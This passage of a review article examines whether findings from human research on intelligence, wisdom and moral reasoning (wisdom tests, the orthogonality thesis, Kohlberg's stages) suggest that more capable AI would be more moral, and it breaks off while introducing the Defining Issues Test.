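# What human research on wisdom, intelligence and moral development implies for AI

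## The question and the terms needed to read the evidence

Psychologists have measured differences in people's intelligence for more than a century, and differences in their wisdom, moral reasoning and readiness to help others for several decades. Many have also checked whether people who do well on mental tests give more sensible answers to hard problems in life, cheat less or donate more. The results bear on artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems have become much more capable within a few years. If more intelligent or more experienced people also tend to be wiser or kinder, the same might be true of AI, in which case more capable systems would be somewhat safer. That depends on why these traits go together in people and whether the same cause operates in AI.

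### What people already expect

In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) tested whether people expect a more intelligent AI to be more moral. They ran nine studies with British adults and preregistered each one, meaning they put their predictions and planned analyses on record before collecting data. They report 3,895 participants in total, although the nine samples they list add up to 3,913.

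Four of the nine studies were pilots. In one, participants read that experts expected AI either to surpass human intelligence soon or never to match it. Those who read the optimistic forecast expected future AI to be more moral, rating it 3.20 on average against 2.57 on a scale from 1 to 7. In another, participants read about a fictional system, OmegaAI, that had either identified a promising vaccine or produced biological nonsense, and the gap in moral ratings was wider (3.65 against 2.72). Finding a vaccine is also a good deed, however, so Myers and Everett used neutral descriptions of intelligence from then on. In the last two pilots, each participant rated OmegaAI, read about a breakthrough that had made it either far more intelligent or far more moral, and then rated it again. Among the 185 people in each pilot who read about the jump in intelligence, ratings of OmegaAI's morality rose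 by 0.24 points in one pilot and 0.44 in the other.

The main studies added a human for comparison. In one study of 695 people, each group read that experts had found either OmegaAI or a man named Tom to have extremely high or very low intelligence. Participants rated the highly intelligent AI as more moral than the unintelligent one (3.49 against 2.55), and did the same for Tom (4.85 against 4.25). Another 739 people took part in a before-and-after version, in which some read about a sudden jump in intelligence, caused by a machine-learning breakthrough for OmegaAI and by a pill for Tom.

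In giving these ratings, participants might have meant only that a system that knows more also knows more about moral norms, which may well be true. Myers and Everett therefore measured moral competence and moral motivation separately in the remaining studies. For competence, they asked how well the agent knows moral norms, foresees good and bad outcomes, and can justify what it did. For motivation, they asked how much it cares about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. They also told participants to understand intelligence strictly as the ability to achieve whatever goals the agent has, which leaves open whether those goals are good. Participants still expected both moral competence and moral motivation to rise. The table gives average ratings from the two before-and-after studies that compared Tom with OmegaAI.

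| Rating, from 1 to 7 | AI before | AI after | Human before | Human after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality, one question (739 people in the whole study) | 2.43 | 3.54 | 3.99 | 4.22 |
| Moral competence (362 people) | 2.22 | 4.73 | 3.22 | 5.63 |
| Moral motivation (same 362 people) | 2.76 | 4.51 | 3.94 | 4.78 |

The jump in intelligence raised expected competence about equally for both agents, but it raised expected motivation roughly twice as much for the AI as for Tom. This larger effect for AI is less well supported than the basic finding. It did not appear in expected morality or motivation when separate groups read about high and low intelligence. It also did not appear in the final study, in which 365 people directly estimated how much a jump in intelligence would change each trait. They expected motivation to rise by similar amounts in both agents, and competence to rise somewhat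 more.

In the studies with a single morality question, participants still rated the intelligent AI as less moral than the average person. But in the study of 362 people, the AI's average trust rating rose substantially, from 2.48 to 4.52, while Tom's barely changed. Ratings of danger rose in some studies and fell or stayed flat in others.

This evidence shows only what British volunteers believed after reading short descriptions, and those beliefs could be right. Myers and Everett accept that more capable models on the market tend to match human moral judgments more closely, but they credit most of that to deliberate safety training. People who credit it to intelligence would wrongly expect an equally capable model to match human judgments as closely without that training.

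### Intelligence, wisdom and morality

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. General intelligence is what the different tests measure in common, and psychologists usually report it as an IQ or cognitive-ability score. Most IQ scales have an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15 points. Psychologists also distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and vocabulary a person builds up over a lifetime.

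Wisdom has no such settled meaning. The common wisdom model is an attempt at agreement that combines the views of many researchers, and *A Common Model is Essential for a Cumulative Science of Wisdom* defends it against its critics. The model has two parts, moral aspirations and "perspectival metacognition". Metacognition is monitoring one's own thinking and choosing how to think about a problem. The review *Navigating the unknown* describes the perspectival kind as recognizing the limits of what one knows, bringing different viewpoints together, and keeping track of uncertainty and change. Wise reasoning is this style of thought applied to an actual problem, and it usually also includes a search for compromise.

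If a test of wisdom follows the moral half of the definition by awarding points for caring about the common good, high scorers will look kinder than low scorers partly because of how psychologists built the test. A link between good conduct and wise reasoning measured without the moral half would be more informative.

Moral competence, as Myers and Everett define it, means knowing moral norms, foreseeing harm and being able to justify a judgment. Moral motivation, in their definition, means being moved to act on what one judges right. Prosocial behavior is action that benefits others, such as giving, voting or cooperating. It is the easiest of the three to observe, but it is weak evidence of motive. A donation to a hospital is prosocial even if the donor made it to get their name on a wing, because patients benefit just as much.

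A person can be high in some of these traits and low in others. Myers and Everett use the example of psychopathy, whose central features include a lack of empathy. Some people with psychopathy are highly intelligent and understand moral norms quite well but feel little desire to follow them, so they have high moral competence but low moral motivation. Conversely, someone who would do poorly on a reasoning test and could not say much about why cruelty is wrong may spend every weekend caring for a sick neighbor.

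The same separation complicates research on AI. A researcher can test whether a system knows the norms and observe what it does, but must infer its motivation, if it has any, from those observations and from how its developers trained it.

### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis is the best-known position on intelligence and goals among people who study the risks of AI. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something that an agent pursues for its own sake. An extremely intelligent system could, for example, have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on an island.

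Bostrom allows that a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and that an agent with an urgent wish to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long. He uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This overlaps with what IQ tests measure, but it is a broader ability to get things done, and it doesn't require sensible ends.

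In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Armstrong defended a narrower version: "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals". Armstrong excluded goals that are too complex for an agent to work with or that refer to the agent's own intelligence. For systems people could actually build, Armstrong aimed only for the weaker conclusion that high intelligence constrains the possible final goals extremely little.

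Both philosophers make claims about what is possible. Tall people tend to be heavier than short people, but some tall people weigh very little. Similarly, the orthogonality thesis could be true even if intelligence and good conduct were correlated among humans, or among existing language models (AI systems trained to predict text and then, usually, to be helpful and safe). The absence of a correlation would not prove the thesis either, because a small set of actual agents cannot show what all possible agents could be like.

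Armstrong opens with a list of famous scientists whose ethics ranged from humanitarian (Darwin) through vindictive (Newton) to evil (Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare program in the Second World War). These examples show that great intelligence and bad conduct can occur in one person, but not how often they do, which matters a good deal to developers and regulators. Real AI systems are built by particular companies using particular methods, and Armstrong expects their builders to aim at a narrow part of the range of possible goals. Finding out how intelligence and conduct are related among the agents these methods produce requires measurement.

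### Reading a correlation

The usual measurement is a correlation, written *r*, a number from −1 to 1 for how closely two traits go together. At 1 the two rise together in a perfect straight line, at −1 one falls in a straight line as the other rises, and at 0 they have no linear relation. Values in between are hard to picture. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, offered a translation. Pick two people at random and note which of them is higher on the first trait. The chance that the same person is also higher on the second trait is

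1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

with the arcsine in radians. The formula assumes that the traits jointly follow a normal distribution, the two-trait version of the bell curve.

Subtracting one person's scores from the other's gives two differences, one for each trait. Each is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the correlation between them is again *r*. If many such pairs are plotted as points, and the plot is rescaled so that the cloud of points is round, the points with both differences positive fill a wedge with its tip at the center. With no correlation the wedge is a right angle, a quarter of the full circle, and a correlation of *r* widens it by arcsin(*r*). Its share of the cloud is therefore 1/4 + arcsin(*r*)/2π. Both differences are negative just as often, which also counts as agreement, so doubling the share gives Dunlap's formula.

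For *r* = .20 the arcsine is about .201, and the chance comes to 56%. In other words, someone who bet that the more intelligent of two strangers was also the more generous would win 56 times in 100 if the correlation were .20, against 50 times with a coin. Wuensch (2015), in the teaching notes *CL*, lists the chance for a range of correlations:

| Correlation (*r*) | .00 | .10 | .20 | .30 | .40 | .50 | .70 | .90 |
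|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the higher person on one trait is higher on the other | 50% | 53% | 56% | 60% | 63% | 67% | 75% | 86% |

The correlation between the heights of fathers and sons is .40 in data that the statistician Karl Pearson published in 1896. If one man is taller than another, there is a 63% chance that his son is taller than the other man's son.

A weak correlation between two traits matters more when people differ a lot on one of them. With *r* = .20, a person two standard deviations above average on one trait (an IQ of 130, say) has about a 66% chance of being above average on the other. Extrapolating this pattern indefinitely would be a mistake, because a correlation summarizes the people in a sample, and no human sample includes anyone with the abilities that AI researchers mean by superintelligence.

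A correlation also doesn't establish a cause. Intelligent people might be more honest because intelligence makes them so, or because something else, such as a secure childhood, raised both their test scores and their honesty. The difference matters for AI because a language model has no childhood, so if childhood explains the correlation, making a model more intelligent may not make it more honest.

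An experiment would settle whether intelligence makes people more honest, but researchers cannot assign IQ at random. Comparing identical twins is a partial substitute. They have the same genes and usually grow up in the same home, so if intelligence itself has this effect, the more intelligent twin should on average be more honest. If the twins are equally honest, something they share is the likelier explanation for any link between intelligence and honesty in the wider population.

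Measurement error can distort this comparison, as Gustavson, Torvik and colleagues (2024) showed in *Familial confounding or measurement error?* They simulated pairs of siblings in which one trait had a real effect of 0.3 on another and family background played no part in the link. When 40% of the variation in scores for the first trait was random error and the siblings' scores had a correlation of .60, the comparison within pairs gave an effect of zero, because all the differences between siblings' scores were random error. The distortion grows as siblings become more alike, and identical twins have very similar IQ scores. A twin study that finds no effect of intelligence therefore weakens the case that intelligence is a cause, but doesn't rule it out.

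## Wisdom measured by rated answers and by questionnaires

Psychologists measure wisdom in two main ways. Some ask people to talk through a difficult problem and have raters score their answers, which gives a measure of performance wisdom. Others give people a questionnaire about themselves, which gives a measure of self-reported wisdom. The two measures agree only weakly, so whether intelligent or older people score as wiser depends a good deal on the test.

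### The Berlin wisdom paradigm

A group around Paul Baltes at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin introduced the first psychological test of wisdom in 1990. The group treated wisdom as expertise in how to live. Problems about how to live seldom have one right answer, so raters judged the quality of a person's thinking instead of counting correct answers.

Dong, Weststrate and Fournier (2023), in *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research*, describe the procedure. Participants get a short description of a difficult situation in the life of a fictitious person. In one of these, a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away, and the participant has to say what one could consider and do. The participant thinks aloud and the researchers transcribe the answer. Trained raters then judge the transcript by five criteria:

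- factual knowledge about human nature, relationships and how people develop over a life
- procedural knowledge, meaning strategies for giving advice and making life decisions
- life-span contextualism, or attention to how age, culture and circumstances affect the problem
- value relativism, or acceptance that other people and societies hold different values
- recognition and management of uncertainty

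In *How to measure wisdom*, Glück, König and colleagues (2013) used ten student raters, two for each criterion, and trained them with the Berlin group's manual. Each rater scored how closely the answer matched an ideal one, from 1 (very little correspondence) to 7 (very strong correspondence). The ten ratings together made up the wisdom score. Participants in such studies don't know the criteria or that the interview is a test of wisdom.

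Here are two invented answers to the problem of the 15-year-old, followed by invented ratings.

The weak answer: "She can't, she's fifteen. Somebody should tell her no and keep her away from the boy until she gets over it."

The strong answer reads, "I'd want to know why it has to be right away. She might be pregnant, or trying to get away from somebody at home, or just in love, and I'd do something different in each case. Feelings change fast at that age, so I'd ask her what she would lose by waiting a year. I'd also want her to talk to an adult who has nothing to gain either way. The law here wouldn't allow it, but where her grandparents grew up it may have been normal, and her family may care more about honor than about whether she's happy. I don't agree with that, but I'd have to understand it to get anywhere with them. I've never met her, so I could be wrong about all of this, and I'd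 try to avoid anything she couldn't undo."

| Criterion | Weak | Strong | Reason for the invented ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 2 | 5 | The weak answer mentions only her age. The strong one covers several likely motives and how quickly feelings change. |
| Procedural knowledge | 2 | 6 | Forbidding the marriage is a strategy, but a crude one. The strong answer includes questions to ask, a neutral adult and a delay. |
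| Life-span contextualism | 1 | 6 | Only the strong answer considers her stage of life, her home and her family's background. |
| Value relativism | 1 | 5 | Only the strong answer takes the family's values seriously while disagreeing with them. |
| Uncertainty | 1 | 6 | Only the strong answer allows for being wrong, and it includes a way to limit the damage. |
| Average | 1.4 | 5.6 | |

Real answers rarely come close to the ideal. In Glück and colleagues' sample, people whom acquaintances had nominated as especially wise averaged 3.17, and a comparison group averaged 2.62.

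The ratings measure how a person thinks rather than what the person recommends. "Tell her no" may well be good advice for a 15-year-old, but the weak answer would still score near the bottom because it contains little reasoning.

The full procedure is expensive, so some researchers collect written answers and ask untrained raters for a single overall judgment based on their own understanding of wisdom. Dong and colleagues report that these judgments correlate moderately to strongly with the trained ratings. The five criteria therefore seem reasonably close to what ordinary readers recognize as wise.

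### Thinking about oneself and about conflicts

A person can give a stranger excellent advice and still handle their own life badly. Ursula Staudinger and colleagues developed the Bremen wisdom paradigm to measure insight into one's own life. Participants think aloud about what they are like as friends: how they typically behave, what they do when things get difficult, why they do it, and what they would like to change. Raters apply five criteria adapted from the Berlin ones: self-knowledge, strategies for growth and for handling emotions, awareness of one's dependence on others, self-criticism without defensiveness, and tolerance of ambiguity. Someone who says "I'm a loyal friend, but people always let me down" would probably score low on most of them.

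The psychologist Igor Grossmann's task measures wise reasoning about conflicts. Participants read either a newspaper article about a conflict in society or a letter to an advice column about a personal one. They say how they expect the conflict to develop and why. Raters check these answers for six things: taking the viewpoints of the people involved, expecting change, considering more than one possible outcome, recognizing the limits of one's knowledge, looking for compromise, and looking for a resolution.

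The stories contain more detail than the Berlin problems, so participants need to supply less themselves. The raters also give no separate marks for factual or procedural knowledge about life. If intelligent people score high on the Berlin problems mainly because they know a lot, their advantage should be smaller on Grossmann's task.

### Wisdom questionnaires

Questionnaires are much cheaper than rating answers, and their designers usually treat wisdom as a kind of personality as well as a way of thinking. The 39 items in Monika Ardelt's Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale cover a desire to understand life deeply (the cognitive dimension), a willingness to look at things from several sides (the reflective dimension), and compassion for others (the affective dimension). Many items are unwise statements, such as that almost everyone is either honest or crooked, and participants score points by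 disagreeing with them.

The Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale, by Jeffrey Dean Webster, has 40 statements about difficult life experiences, reminiscence, openness, humor and the handling of emotions. For example, people score higher if they say they can laugh at their own embarrassments. The Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory covers inner peace and a feeling of connection with other people and the world.

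In the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, participants recall an actual conflict with a close friend, including when it happened and what they thought and felt. They then rate 21 statements about how they reasoned at the time, such as whether they put themselves in the other person's shoes. Its designers hoped that people would flatter themselves less about one conflict than about their character in general.

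Glück and colleagues gave the first three questionnaires and the Berlin interview to one group of Austrians. They asked on the radio and in newspapers for nominations of wise people, recruited 47 of the nominees, and added 123 other adults. To save money, they transcribed and scored the Berlin interviews of only 94 participants, half of them nominees.

If all four tests measured one trait well, they would correlate highly. The Berlin score correlated at only .23 to .30 with the questionnaires. Two of the questionnaires, Ardelt's and Webster's, correlated at .26 with each other. By the pair-comparison formula, this means that if you pick two people at random, the one who scores higher on one of these questionnaires will also score higher on the other about 58% of the time. The third questionnaire, the self-transcendence inventory, correlated more strongly with these two (.50 and .58).

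A factor analysis, which groups scores that rise and fall together, produced three groups. They corresponded roughly to Webster's questionnaire, Ardelt's questionnaire and the Berlin ratings, and were nearly independent of one another (correlations of .11 to .17). Nominees outscored the comparison group on all four tests, so each test probably measures something that people mean by "wise", but a finding about one score does not necessarily apply to the others.

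### Age and wisdom

Dong and colleagues pooled three decades of research results, many of them unpublished. The table gives the average correlations. An asterisk marks a correlation too close to zero, given the amount of data, to rule out chance. Openness and agreeableness are personality traits. Open people seek out new ideas and experiences, and agreeable people are warm and considerate.

| Wisdom test | Age | Intelligence | Openness | Agreeableness |
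|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tests | .04 | .12 | .29 | .21 |
| All questionnaires | .04 | .03* | .34 | .28 |
| All rated tests | .05* | .15 | .18 | .04* |
| Berlin | −.02* | .22 | .21 | .04* |
| Bremen | .03* | .08* | .13 | .04* |
| Grossmann's conflict task | .11 | .05* | .04* | .04* |

The average correlation between age and wisdom comes from 139 correlations in 98 samples. A correlation of .04 means that the older of two randomly chosen people has about a 51% chance of being the wiser. Grossmann's was the only rated test on which older people scored higher, and the difference was small.

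In samples mostly of people over 60, the correlation was −.11, so the older participants in those samples tended to score somewhat lower. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from −.23 to almost zero. A decline late in life would still be unsurprising, because the ability to solve unfamiliar problems declines too.

A correlation near zero between age and wisdom scores could also mean that scores rise and then fall, and the pattern differs between tests. According to the review *Finding the Balance to Quiet the Striving*, scores on three of the common measures peak between about 40 and 60, while scores on Grossmann's task rise with age. On the situated scale, young and old people rate their own reasoning as wiser than middle-aged people rate theirs.

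Reaching adulthood seems to matter more for wisdom than aging does after that. A 2001 study by Pasupathi and colleagues, cited by Dong and colleagues, found that adults did better than adolescents on the Berlin criterion of recognizing and managing uncertainty. Glück and colleagues compared adults aged 19 to 95 and found that the top-scoring quarter was not older than the rest on any of the four tests, and was younger on Ardelt's questionnaire.

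In *The Ontogenetic Course and Multicomponent Nature of Wise Reasoning*, Darboh (2023) compared 181 younger and 163 older adults, all neurologically healthy. The older adults described themselves as wiser on questionnaires, but the two groups did equally well on the Berlin problems.

Darboh also pooled 52 studies of age and found an average effect of 0.13 standard deviations (a correlation of about .06), close to the figure Dong and colleagues obtained. Age effects were larger in tests of insight into life in general (0.44 on average) than in tests of insight into oneself (0.05). The larger effect seems to support the idea that old people give good advice, but it may reflect Grossmann's way of testing more than advice in general. At least 13 of the 32 results behind it came from Grossmann's interview studies, partly because Darboh counted the parts of a test separately.

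All the studies that Dong and colleagues pooled compared people of different ages at one time. The older people went to school in earlier decades and probably had fewer years of education. If education raises wisdom scores, this difference could hide a benefit of getting older. Only studies that follow the same people for decades could settle this. Most of the samples came from Europe and North America, and Grossmann's comparisons of countries suggest that the relation between age and wisdom varies with culture.

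Most wisdom researchers think people become wiser by reflecting on what happens to them, which some do at 30 and others never do. They therefore did not expect age itself to make people much wiser.

### Intelligence and wisdom

There is less evidence on intelligence, with 56 correlations from 17 samples. The average correlation between intelligence and scores on the Berlin test is .22, so the more intelligent of two people has about a 57% chance of also scoring higher on wisdom. Intelligence has no reliable relation to scores on the questionnaires. Publication bias does not seem to explain these figures, since about two-fifths of the results were unpublished and Dong and colleagues found the same average correlation in published and unpublished results.

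Random error in the ratings does not explain the Berlin test's low correlation of .22 either. In the Austrian study, raters often disagreed about a single criterion, with correlations between them of .47 to .72, but the combined score was fairly consistent, with a reliability of .85. Dividing .22 by the square root of that reliability estimates the correlation without rating error, which is only about .24.

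Wisdom had an average correlation of .21 with crystallized intelligence and only .07 with fluid intelligence. Dong and colleagues list a 1997 study by Staudinger, Lopez and Baltes among those that also found a stronger relation for crystallized intelligence. It was one of the main early studies to relate Berlin scores to measures of intelligence and personality. Darboh's separate analysis of 22 studies of wisdom and cognition found the same pattern, but with a smaller gap (0.36 against 0.27 standard deviations, or correlations of roughly .18 and .13).

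The Berlin test's scoring may explain its correlation with intelligence. Two of its five criteria are explicitly about knowledge, so a person who knows more about life can earn more points, and vocabulary tests also measure accumulated knowledge. On Grossmann's task, where raters give no separate marks for knowledge, the correlation with intelligence drops to .05. This is consistent with knowledge accounting for most of the Berlin test's correlation, although the tests differ in other ways too.

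Oddly, tests that mix fluid and crystallized items in a single intelligence score correlated with wisdom at only .03, lower than either kind alone. Researchers may have used these mixed tests mostly alongside wisdom questionnaires, where intelligence makes no difference. Dong and colleagues had too few studies to examine combinations of intelligence tests and wisdom measures, so the gap between crystallized and fluid intelligence could also come partly from which ones researchers paired.

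Openness predicts wisdom better than intelligence does overall (.29), and about as well on the Berlin test. Some of this correlation is built into the questionnaires. Webster's scale, which has the highest correlation with openness (.45), includes openness as one of its five parts. The Berlin criteria do not include openness by name, so their correlation of .21 is more informative. People who like unfamiliar ideas may have spent more time thinking about how others live.

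Grossmann's research gives further reason to distinguish wise reasoning from intelligence. Middle-class people usually do better than working-class people on tests of abstract thinking, but *Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts* (Brienza and Grossmann, 2017) found that people of higher social class reasoned less wisely about conflicts between people. The researchers surveyed 2,145 people online in richer and poorer regions and tested 299 working-class and middle-class adults in person. The difference appeared in both participants' own reports and raters' judgments, and it remained when the researchers held fluid and crystallized ability constant.

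Wise reasoning has also been correlated with some aspects of well-being, though not consistently. *Looking Beyond Linear* (Glück, Weststrate and Scherpf, 2022) reports that in Grossmann's 2013 study, people who reasoned more wisely brooded less (−.33), had fewer negative feelings (−.27) and were slightly more satisfied with their lives (.17), but did not have more positive feelings (.01). When Dong and colleagues pooled the available results for Grossmann's task, the average correlation with happiness and life satisfaction was about zero.

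### Whether wisdom requires a minimum of intelligence

Many researchers think that a person needs a certain amount of intelligence to be wise, but that intelligence beyond that makes no difference. A correlation is a poor test of this idea. If the idea were true, a plot of intelligence against wisdom would look like a triangle, with no wise people at the low end of intelligence and both wise and foolish people at the high end. The correlation across the whole group could still be quite small.

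Necessary condition analysis tests for this pattern by measuring the size of the empty corner of the plot, where people high on the outcome but low on the supposed requirement would appear.

Glück and colleagues (2022) used the method to study wisdom and well-being in 155 people aged 23 to 90. Well-being mostly did not correlate significantly with the rated wisdom tests, but the plots still had the triangular shape, with medium to large effects. Wise people tended to be doing well, while many people who were doing well were not wise. Well-being can therefore look like a requirement for wisdom even when the two are only weakly correlated.

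Dong and Fournier (2022) examined whether intelligence, creativity, the ability to find meaning in experience, and the main personality traits are necessary for wisdom. In a review of the evidence, Dong and colleagues count this study and Glück and Scherpf (2022) as some support for the idea that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for wisdom.

An empty corner is easy to overinterpret, though. In a sample of 155, about eight people are in the lowest 5% on any given trait. Even if that trait had nothing to do with wisdom, we would expect fewer than one of those eight to be in the top 5% for wisdom, so the corner would usually be empty by chance. Good evidence would be corners much emptier than chance predicts, preferably in samples with many people of low ability. Volunteers for long interviews about the meaning of life are unlikely to include many such people.

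If the idea is right, gains in intelligence could make wisdom possible for people below the minimum. Among people above it, the very intelligent would be no more likely to be wise than the moderately intelligent.

### Fluency, flattery and hypothetical advice

Raters of the Berlin test work from transcripts, so they may give high marks to people who express themselves well. The Austrian nominees had larger vocabularies and more education than the comparison group whose interviews Glück and colleagues scored (38% had a university degree, against 9%), but they were no better at inductive reasoning. Adjusting for education and vocabulary reduced the nominees' lead on the Berlin test to just short of statistical significance but hardly changed their lead on the questionnaires.

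This result is ambiguous because reading and schooling may make people wiser, in which case the adjustment removed a real difference, or may only make them sound wiser. Having raters score the same answers in plain and in elegant wording would test this directly. The question matters for AI in particular because language models learn from enormous amounts of text and write fluently about almost any problem in life.

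Participants can also guess what the interviewer wants to hear, but they may guess wrong. In an earlier study, Glück and Baltes found that telling people to give a wise answer made some of them do worse.

A more basic weakness of questionnaires is that a wise person should be aware of their own failings and may answer modestly, while a fool may agree with every flattering statement. In the Austrian sample, most questionnaire scores were in the upper half of the scale and most Berlin scores were in the lower half.

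Researchers check for self-flattery by measuring social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Dong and colleagues found that social desirability correlated at .27 with Ardelt's questionnaire, .26 with the self-transcendence inventory, .10 with Webster's scale and .01 with the situated scale, which is about one remembered quarrel. They concluded that self-flattery could not account for the relation between questionnaire scores and personality, although few studies had the necessary data.

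Neither the questionnaires nor the rated tests had a significant negative correlation with narcissism. A good measure of wisdom should have one, because grandiosity and entitlement are close to the opposite of wisdom. But this finding comes from only four samples, so it may not hold up.

Even an honest and accurate score on a rated test shows what a person can do when an interviewer is listening, and they may do much worse on an ordinary day. Glück and colleagues interviewed participants about a serious conflict and a very difficult event in their own lives, and separate raters judged how wise the accounts were. The Berlin score correlated only .22 and .20 with these judgments, and the second correlation was not quite significant, so people who reasoned well about a stranger's disappointments were only slightly more likely to speak wisely about events in their own lives.

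Neither kind of interview records what anyone actually did. A man who talks sensibly about how to treat a grieving friend may still not call the friend. The correlations with age and intelligence above are therefore based only on what people said. Some other evidence is closer to behavior. For example, *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership* (Grossmann and Brienza, 2018) reviews work on wise reasoning and cooperation in economic games.

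It is also unclear how stable a person's wisdom is. People who fill in the situated scale about several conflicts often describe reasoning wisely in one and poorly in another. *Wisdom Reconsidered* (2025) presents wisdom as a process that changes with the situation, not as a fixed trait, and calls for research that follows people over time. Glück and colleagues based each Berlin score on one problem. If a person's reasoning varies that much, one problem is only a rough measure of their usual wisdom, and the true correlation between intelligence and usual wisdom could be higher than the studies suggest.

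### The common model and the place of morality

In July 2019 a group of wisdom researchers met in Toronto to settle their disagreements about what wisdom is. *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues, 2020) presents the result, the common wisdom model, whose two parts are perspectival metacognition and moral aspirations. Ardelt, Grossmann and the three psychologists who later pooled the field's results helped write the paper.

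According to Dong and colleagues, the moral part of wisdom requires wanting to balance one's own interests with those of others, to pursue the truth, and to recognize a shared humanity with people outside one's own group. Good thinking without these aims does not count as wisdom.

There are reasons to include concern for others in the definition of wisdom. A skilled con artist has to understand other people's viewpoints, prepare for several outcomes and recognize the limits of their own knowledge, yet most people would call such a person cunning rather than wise. When surveyed, wisdom experts rated altruism as highly characteristic of wisdom. Laypeople's descriptions of wisdom also commonly include concern for others, although Glück and colleagues note that laypeople disagree about how important it is.

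Under the common model, wise people are good by definition. Suppose a researcher finds someone who does brilliantly on every test of reasoning but cheats their business partners. Under the model, the cheating shows that this person was never wise, so they are not a counterexample. No observation could count against the claim that wise people are good, so the claim provides no evidence about whether better thinking leads to better conduct.

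In their commentary *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind*, Lees and Young (2020) welcomed the model as a significant synthesis but argued that it needed an account of how people work out what others think and feel. Without that ability, people with good aims can do harm, for instance by "helping" a friend who wanted to be left alone. *A Common Model is Essential for a Cumulative Science of Wisdom*, a reply to the commentaries, discusses what morality means in the model and how its moral and metacognitive parts are related. Researchers still need to measure how strongly those parts correlate in people.

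Researchers can avoid the circularity by scoring the two parts separately and checking whether they correlate. Existing data allow a rough version of this check, because the Berlin criteria include little about caring for others, whereas compassion counts towards the score on Ardelt's questionnaire. In the Austrian sample, a measure of empathy correlated at .26 to .39 with the three questionnaires and at −.01 with the Berlin score. Pooled correlations with agreeableness show the same contrast, at .28 for questionnaires and .04 for rated tests.

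People who score as wise on questionnaires also describe themselves as kind, partly because the questions about wisdom and kindness are similar. People who reason well aloud about life's problems don't describe themselves as any kinder than others do. They may still act more kindly than their answers suggest, since empathy and agreeableness were self-reported.

More recently, researchers have studied whether wisdom affects how people use their other abilities. PsyPost's *New psychology research reveals that wisdom acts as a moral compass* reports on two studies of wisdom, creativity, intelligence and helpful or harmful behavior. Creativity was more strongly associated with behavior that benefits others among wiser people. Among less wise people, it was more likely to accompany bad behavior in morally difficult situations. The researchers found no evidence of the same pattern for intelligence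 in either study.

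## Moral development measured by interviews and dilemma tests

Most rater-scored wisdom tests leave out morality, the central subject of research on moral development. In the 1950s the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg began interviewing boys about moral dilemmas. He concluded that people's reasoning about right and wrong develops in a fixed order. His interviews, and a multiple-choice test developed from them, measure one part of moral competence, the ability to justify a moral judgment. Psychologists have since tested many times whether people who are better at this also behave better.

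### Kohlberg's levels and stages

Kohlberg's original sample was 72 boys (Crain, 1985, *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*). He gave them short stories in which someone has to choose between two things that both seem to matter. In the best-known story, a woman is dying of cancer and only one drug might save her. The druggist who discovered it charges ten times what it costs him to make. Her husband, Heinz, can borrow only half the price, and the druggist refuses to sell it for less or let him pay later. Heinz breaks into the store and steals the drug. The interviewer asks whether Heinz should have done this, and then keeps asking why.

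Kohlberg sorted the reasons people gave into six stages, two at each of three levels.

| Level | Stage | What makes an action right |
|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | 1 | Obeying authority and avoiding punishment |
| Preconventional | 2 | Serving one's own interests, if necessary by trading favors |
| Conventional | 3 | Being a good person in the eyes of family and friends |
| Conventional | 4 | Obeying the law and doing one's duty, so that society holds together |
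| Postconventional | 5 | Respecting basic rights, and rules that people could freely agree to |
| Postconventional | 6 | Following universal principles of justice, even against the law |

People can defend the same choice at any level. Here are three invented answers, all in favor of stealing the drug.

- Preconventional: "He should take it. He needs her at home, and they won't lock him up for long over one bottle of medicine."
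- Conventional: "He should take it. A decent husband looks after his wife, and her family would never forgive him if he just let her die."
- Postconventional: "He should take it. We have property laws because they make life better for everyone. I don't think anyone would agree to a law that puts a profit above a life if they didn't know whether they'd end up as the druggist or the sick woman."

Someone who thinks Heinz should not steal could also be at any of these levels. They might fear prison, believe that good citizens obey the law, or argue that other patients have an equal claim to the drug. Kohlberg scored the reasons and ignored the choice, because a ten-year-old and a judge may both answer "yes" but understand the problem differently.

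The scoring reflects a moral judgment, though, because Kohlberg believed that the higher stages were morally better as well as later in development. He modeled the sixth stage on the work of the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that just principles are those people would choose without knowing their own place in society. The last invented answer uses a version of this argument.

### The long-term follow-up

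Anne Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues followed the original participants to check whether each child goes through the stages in order, which interviewing children of different ages at one time cannot show. According to Simply Psychology, they tested 58 of the participants six times over 27 years, and the results supported Kohlberg's conclusions.

Macmillan's textbook graph *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24* shows that reasoning at Stages 1 and 2 declined sharply in early adolescence. Stage 3 became more common and then less so, while Stage 4 increased steadily through adolescence and young adulthood. Stage 5 also increased with age but remained rare. Crain reports that Kohlberg eventually stopped scoring Stage 6, partly because researchers were not finding people who consistently reasoned that way.

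The sample was entirely male and relatively well off, which makes it a narrow basis for a theory about everyone. Few people reached the top stages, even though Kohlberg had defined the whole sequence by its intended endpoint. In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) call this rarity one of the most serious problems with his research, and they suspect that the interview was part of the cause.

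### The Defining Issues Test

In the 1970s James Rest, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, developed the Defining Issues Test as a quicker way to measure moral reasoning. Participants read a dilemma and say what the person in it should do. They then rate the importance of 12 short considerations and rank the four most important, without having to explain their reasoning.

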